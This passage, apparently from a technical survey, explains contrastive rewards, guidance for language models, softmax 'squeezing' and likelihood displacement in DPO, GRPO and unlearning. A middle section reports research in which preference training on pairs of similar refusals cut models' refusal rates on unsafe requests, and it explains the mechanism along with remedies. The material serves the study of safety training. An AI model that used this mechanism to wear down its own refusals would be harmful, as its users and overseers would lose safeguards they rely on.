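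An answer to the positive prompt isn't always the better one. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much better it was. Their method, DLMA, gives an answer a to a question q the reward

r(a) = log π(a | p+, q) − log π(a | p−, q)

where π is the model's probability and p+ and p− are the opposed prompts. This is the log ratio that the relative reward and guidance share under ideal conditions, but it comes from the generator's own probabilities, as in guidance.

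The subtraction cancels whatever makes an answer improbable under both prompts, such as its length. Suppose a long answer has log probabilities of −200 and −215 under the positive and negative prompts, and a short one has −20 and −25. The short answer scores 180 higher under the positive prompt alone, but the long answer has the larger difference, 15 compared with 5.

DLMA then trains on the pairs with a modified version of DPO. Let D be the log of an answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. With R = r(a1) − r(a2), where a1 is the answer to the positive prompt, the loss is

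−log s( β (D1 − D2) − β1 clip(R, −40, 40) )

where s is the logistic function. Liu, Bai and colleagues set β to 0.1 and β1 to 0.2. If R is −40, the supposedly better answer looks much worse, and the pair's gradient starts at about 0.03% of its maximum strength. If R is 40, the gradient stays above half strength until D1 − D2 reaches 80.

For pairs of answers written by Llama2-7B, the sign of R agreed with human judgements 79.4% of the time. When the same model was asked which answer was better, its choices agreed with human judgements only 56.8% of the time. But for pairs from an existing dataset, the sign of R agreed with human judgements 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that text from other sources also differs in ways unrelated to the attribute, so a pair of prompts may not isolate it.

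On a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred DLMA's answers to RLCD's in 43% of comparisons and RLCD's in 25%. DLMA also beat DPO trained on human labels, by 45% to 34%. Most of the gain seems to come from how the pairs are made, since DLMA beat a version that generated both answers from the same prompt by 53% to 24%. It beat a version without R in the loss by only 30% to 17%.

### Subtracting the reward of an ordinary answer

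A reward can also be compared with what the model would have earned before training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, generate k answers to each prompt with the model before reinforcement learning and subtract their average reward:

r_contrast(x, y) = r(x, y) − average of r(x, y_base)

Here x is the prompt, y is the new answer and y_base is one of the earlier answers. If the reward model gives every answer to a prompt two extra points, the subtraction removes them. But it can't remove a preference for long answers, because it lowers the score of every new answer to that prompt by the same amount.

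The contrastive reward subtracts the same constant from every answer to a prompt, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. The tilted distribution doesn't change either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds, for instance from less random variation in the updates. SRPO differs in that it subtracts a different amount for each image, which changes which images rank highest.

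Shen, Zhang and colleagues also rescale the contrastive reward so that its average matches that of the plain reward. If plain rewards average 4 and contrastive ones 0.5, this multiplies differences in reward between answers by 8, which has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by 8. Part of the improvement could come from this rescaling.

When GPT-4 and people evaluated Llama-7B, the contrastive reward won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 14.7% on harmlessness. On another safety dataset, it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%. The rest were ties. Its lead over PPO on helpfulness grew from 2.9 percentage points with one baseline answer to 18.5 with five. With Mistral-7B, the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed (6.90 against 6.88), but the average success rate of attacks designed to get harmful answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

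### Guidance for text

Classifier-free guidance needs almost no adaptation for language models. As Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, leaving out the prompt gives an unconditional prediction without any special training. For each next token, the sampler computes

log P(token | c−) + w [ log P(token | c) − log P(token | c−) ]

and renormalises. The negative prompt c− can be empty. Because the sampler renormalises after every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far, whole answers don't exactly follow the intended combination of the two distributions. Guidance for images misses its target too, though for a different reason.

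A low weight often helped. At w = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. The loss of variety was clearest in programming. The table shows how often CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing code, solved a task in one attempt and in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Guidance weight | One attempt | 100 attempts |
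|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Sanchez and colleagues also tried negative prompts with a chatbot. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction, and the wanted prompt was the same instruction with a change, such as asking for a sad response. At w = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the changed instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and the answers stayed equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined from w = 4.

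The ratio in the formula can favour very unlikely tokens, as in the Gaussian example of over-penalising. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 with the negative prompt. At w = 3, guidance multiplies its probability by 100², giving it a weight of 10. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 with both prompts keeps a weight of 0.5.

*DExperts*, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), prevents this by first discarding tokens that the main model considers unlikely. It then adjusts the logits, the numbers that a language model turns into probabilities:

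z + α (z+ − z−)

The logits z come from the main model, z+ from an "expert" trained on wanted text, and z− from an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the expert on non-toxic online comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones, then used both to steer GPT-2. They also tested a version that uses the main model as the expert, which turns the formula into classifier-free guidance with a weight of 1 + α.

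| Method | Chance of toxic text in 25 attempts | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, both (large) | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert and anti-expert both write in the style of online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels that style and leaves mainly their difference in toxicity. With only the anti-expert, the sampler also moves away from the ordinary style of comments, which probably explains the loss of fluency and variety. Peysakhovich and Berman's reward-weighted guidance (2026) continues this work with a reward that can change after training.

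### What a penalty does to the other tokens

All these contrasts have a wanted side. Training that only pushes a token down has to send its probability somewhere, and the softmax function determines where. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k)

Suppose training takes a gradient step of size η to lower the log probability of token y. Then

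- z_y falls by η (1 − p_y)
- every other logit z_j rises by η p_j

The most likely tokens therefore get the largest boost. The table shows how one step with η = 1 affects a choice between three tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| After penalising C | 0.806 | 0.183 | 0.011 |
| After penalising A | 0.581 | 0.360 | 0.059 |

When training penalises token C, the probability of token B falls by more than a quarter, even though training does not penalise B. This happens because B's logit rises by only 0.25, while A's rises by 0.70. When training penalises A instead, both other tokens gain probability.

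For a small step, token j gains probability only if

p_j > (sum of all squared probabilities) − p_y

The sum of squares is 0.555 here. Penalising C sets the threshold at 0.505, which only A exceeds. Penalising A sets it below zero, so both other tokens gain probability. The harm is therefore greatest when the model is already confident and the penalised token was unlikely. The push doesn't weaken as the token's probability falls, because 1 − p_y approaches 1.

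In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training penalises a label. They prove that in logistic regression, the penalised label loses probability and the most likely of the other labels gains. The remaining labels tend to lose probability too, especially when the distribution is concentrated on a few labels or the penalised label was already unlikely. Language models behave in a more complicated way because they share weights across all contexts, but experiments with them agreed with the analysis.

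The effect helps explain why DPO can make even preferred answers less likely. Developers often train on answers written by people or other models, to which the model being trained assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland found that the probabilities of preferred answers, rejected answers and every similar answer they tracked fell during such training. They argue that the probability moved to the outputs that were already most likely, which may be why some models start repeating phrases. Their remedy is to train first on both the preferred and the rejected answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that the rejected answers are less unlikely when DPO penalises them.

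Later work supports the point about unlikely answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the squeezing effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from preferred ones. DPO reduces the gradient on such pairs, but often not by enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where a negative gradient makes errors grow fastest. It proposes an optimiser that avoids steep regions, much as Kim and Sim's method avoids steep rewards for images.

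### When refusals turn into compliance

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, just as Diffusion-DPO's loss can fall while both prediction errors rise. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and they study where the lost probability goes.

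The first experiments used the simplest case, training a model on one prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

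The explanation uses the same algebra as SRPO's text vectors. Each token has a vector W, and the model computes its logit as the dot product of W with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. Razin and colleagues prove that, apart from an amount common to all tokens, the log probability of any third token z changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_preferred − W_rejected)

Suppose the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1), which cancels most of the negation the two answers share and leaves a small component in the direction of "Yes". The dot product of this difference with "Yes" is 0.2, so "Yes" gains. Its dot product with "No" is −0.2, which works against the preferred token, although training also changes the token vectors in favour of "No".

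Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training penalised one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. Sampling answers from the model being trained therefore doesn't prevent displacement when the two answers are alike.

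To find harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors along each answer, giving h_w for the preferred answer and h_l for the rejected one, and compute

h_w · h_l − |h_w|²

A high value means that the model represents the two answers similarly. When training used groups of pairs with increasing values, the preferred answers lost more probability each time. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected values prevented the fall in refusals and raised them above their starting level.

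### Penalties on answers that are almost right

GRPO compares a model's own answers, so its penalties usually fall on text the model is fairly likely to produce. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, nevertheless found a milder form of displacement. For each mathematics question, they generated eight answers, made a single GRPO update, measured how much more likely the correct answers had become and then reset the model. The correct answers became only slightly more likely for many questions, and less likely for some. Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger, often several times as large.

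The smallest gains came from questions whose wrong answers were nearly right. Some of these answers contained mostly correct reasoning, and others reached the right result in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same penalty, even the tokens in correct steps. The penalty can also be large. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65.

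Yet Qwen-Math-1.5B scored 1.3% lower on average when trained only on its correct answers, with no penalties for wrong ones, than with ordinary GRPO. A larger rise in the probability of particular correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new questions. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lowered the probability of correct ones, which improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

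*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) connects the same effect to the collapse of models trained to use search tools. It identifies two causes: wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, and wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those of correct ones. The first matches Ren and Sutherland's explanation and the second matches Razin and colleagues', so fixing one may not fix the other.

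### Limiting the push

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, protects the preferred answer directly. With D_w and D_l as the log ratios to the reference model for the preferred and rejected answers, its loss is

−log s( β [ D_w − D_l − λ max(0, −D_w) ] )

The last term is zero unless the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model. Suppose D_w = −1 and D_l = −5. Ordinary DPO gives a comfortable margin of 4. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive gives a margin of −1, and raising D_w now reduces the loss six times as fast as lowering D_l by the same amount.

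Razin and colleagues tested a related remedy, adding a supervised term that always raises the probability of the preferred answer. It kept the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data raised the rate more. Both kinds of loss protect only the listed answer, so when that answer is a refusal, the many other ways a model can refuse may still become less likely.

Some tasks have no preferred answer at all. In unlearning, a developer wants the model to stop producing certain text, such as private data. The simplest method lowers the log probability of that text by gradient ascent, but this objective has no minimum, and the model eventually breaks down. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the preferred answer from DPO's loss and keeps the rest:

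(2/β) log( 1 + ρ^β )

where ρ is the text's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. At β = 0.9, the setting used in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the factor is 0.03 once the text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, compared with 0.77 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

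The factor limits how long the push lasts but doesn't change its direction. In the three-token example, the first step against C would be the same as under gradient ascent, and B would still lose probability. Negative Preference Optimization therefore prevents runaway training more reliably than it prevents squeezing.

### Learning only from wrong answers

Although penalties can do a lot of damage, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a model only by penalising its wrong answers improved its reasoning and preserved the variety of its answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines an equivalent method for GRPO that uses only the samples with a negative advantage.

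The softmax example explains much of the apparent conflict. A model that samples its own answers is mostly penalised for answers it is likely to give. If A is wrong, penalising it moves probability to B and C, which makes the model's answers more varied. Penalising C would lower B's probability, but the model samples C only once in 20 attempts. In DPO on other people's text, by contrast, nearly every penalty may fall on an unlikely answer.

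In fact, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones have the same average effect when the model samples its own answers. Suppose A and B are right and C is wrong. Giving right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0 changes the three logits, on average over many samples, in proportion to

(0.035, 0.0125, −0.0475)

Giving right answers a reward of 0 and wrong ones −1 produces the same average gradient as giving them 1 and 0, because the two rewards differ only by a constant.

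Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from training on a limited number of samples, or from using the same samples for several updates. Training on wrong answers plausibly preserves variety because it stops once the model gets a question right and has no wrong answers left to train on. Training on right answers continues past that point and strengthens whichever ones the model happens to sample, so one can gradually crowd out others that are just as good. GRPO avoids this when every answer in a group is right, because all the advantages are then zero.

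The studies also measure different things. Ren and Sutherland, like Razin and colleagues, tracked the probabilities of particular answers, while the work on negative reinforcement tests whether the model reaches a correct result. In mathematics, many different texts reach the same result, so the model can become less likely to write one correct solution and more likely to write another. When a refusal loses probability, that probability may go to a harmful answer instead.

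Newer studies suggest that models can learn things from wrong answers that they don't learn from right ones. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO's loss. The negative half had no clear influence on what the model learned about data like its training set, but later in training it helped shape the model's behaviour on other data. The paper suggests this may be why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

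*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that the most useful wrong answers contain plausible reasoning. It trains a separate model to write such answers and uses them to improve the main model. It also cites 2025 work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random errors.

Near misses also caused the most displacement in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Both results can hold, because a near miss shows exactly where the reasoning went wrong, but penalising the whole answer applies the same penalty to all of its correct steps. That favours penalising individual tokens rather than whole answers. The same reasoning should apply to image generators such as Janus-Pro, which also choose each token with a softmax.
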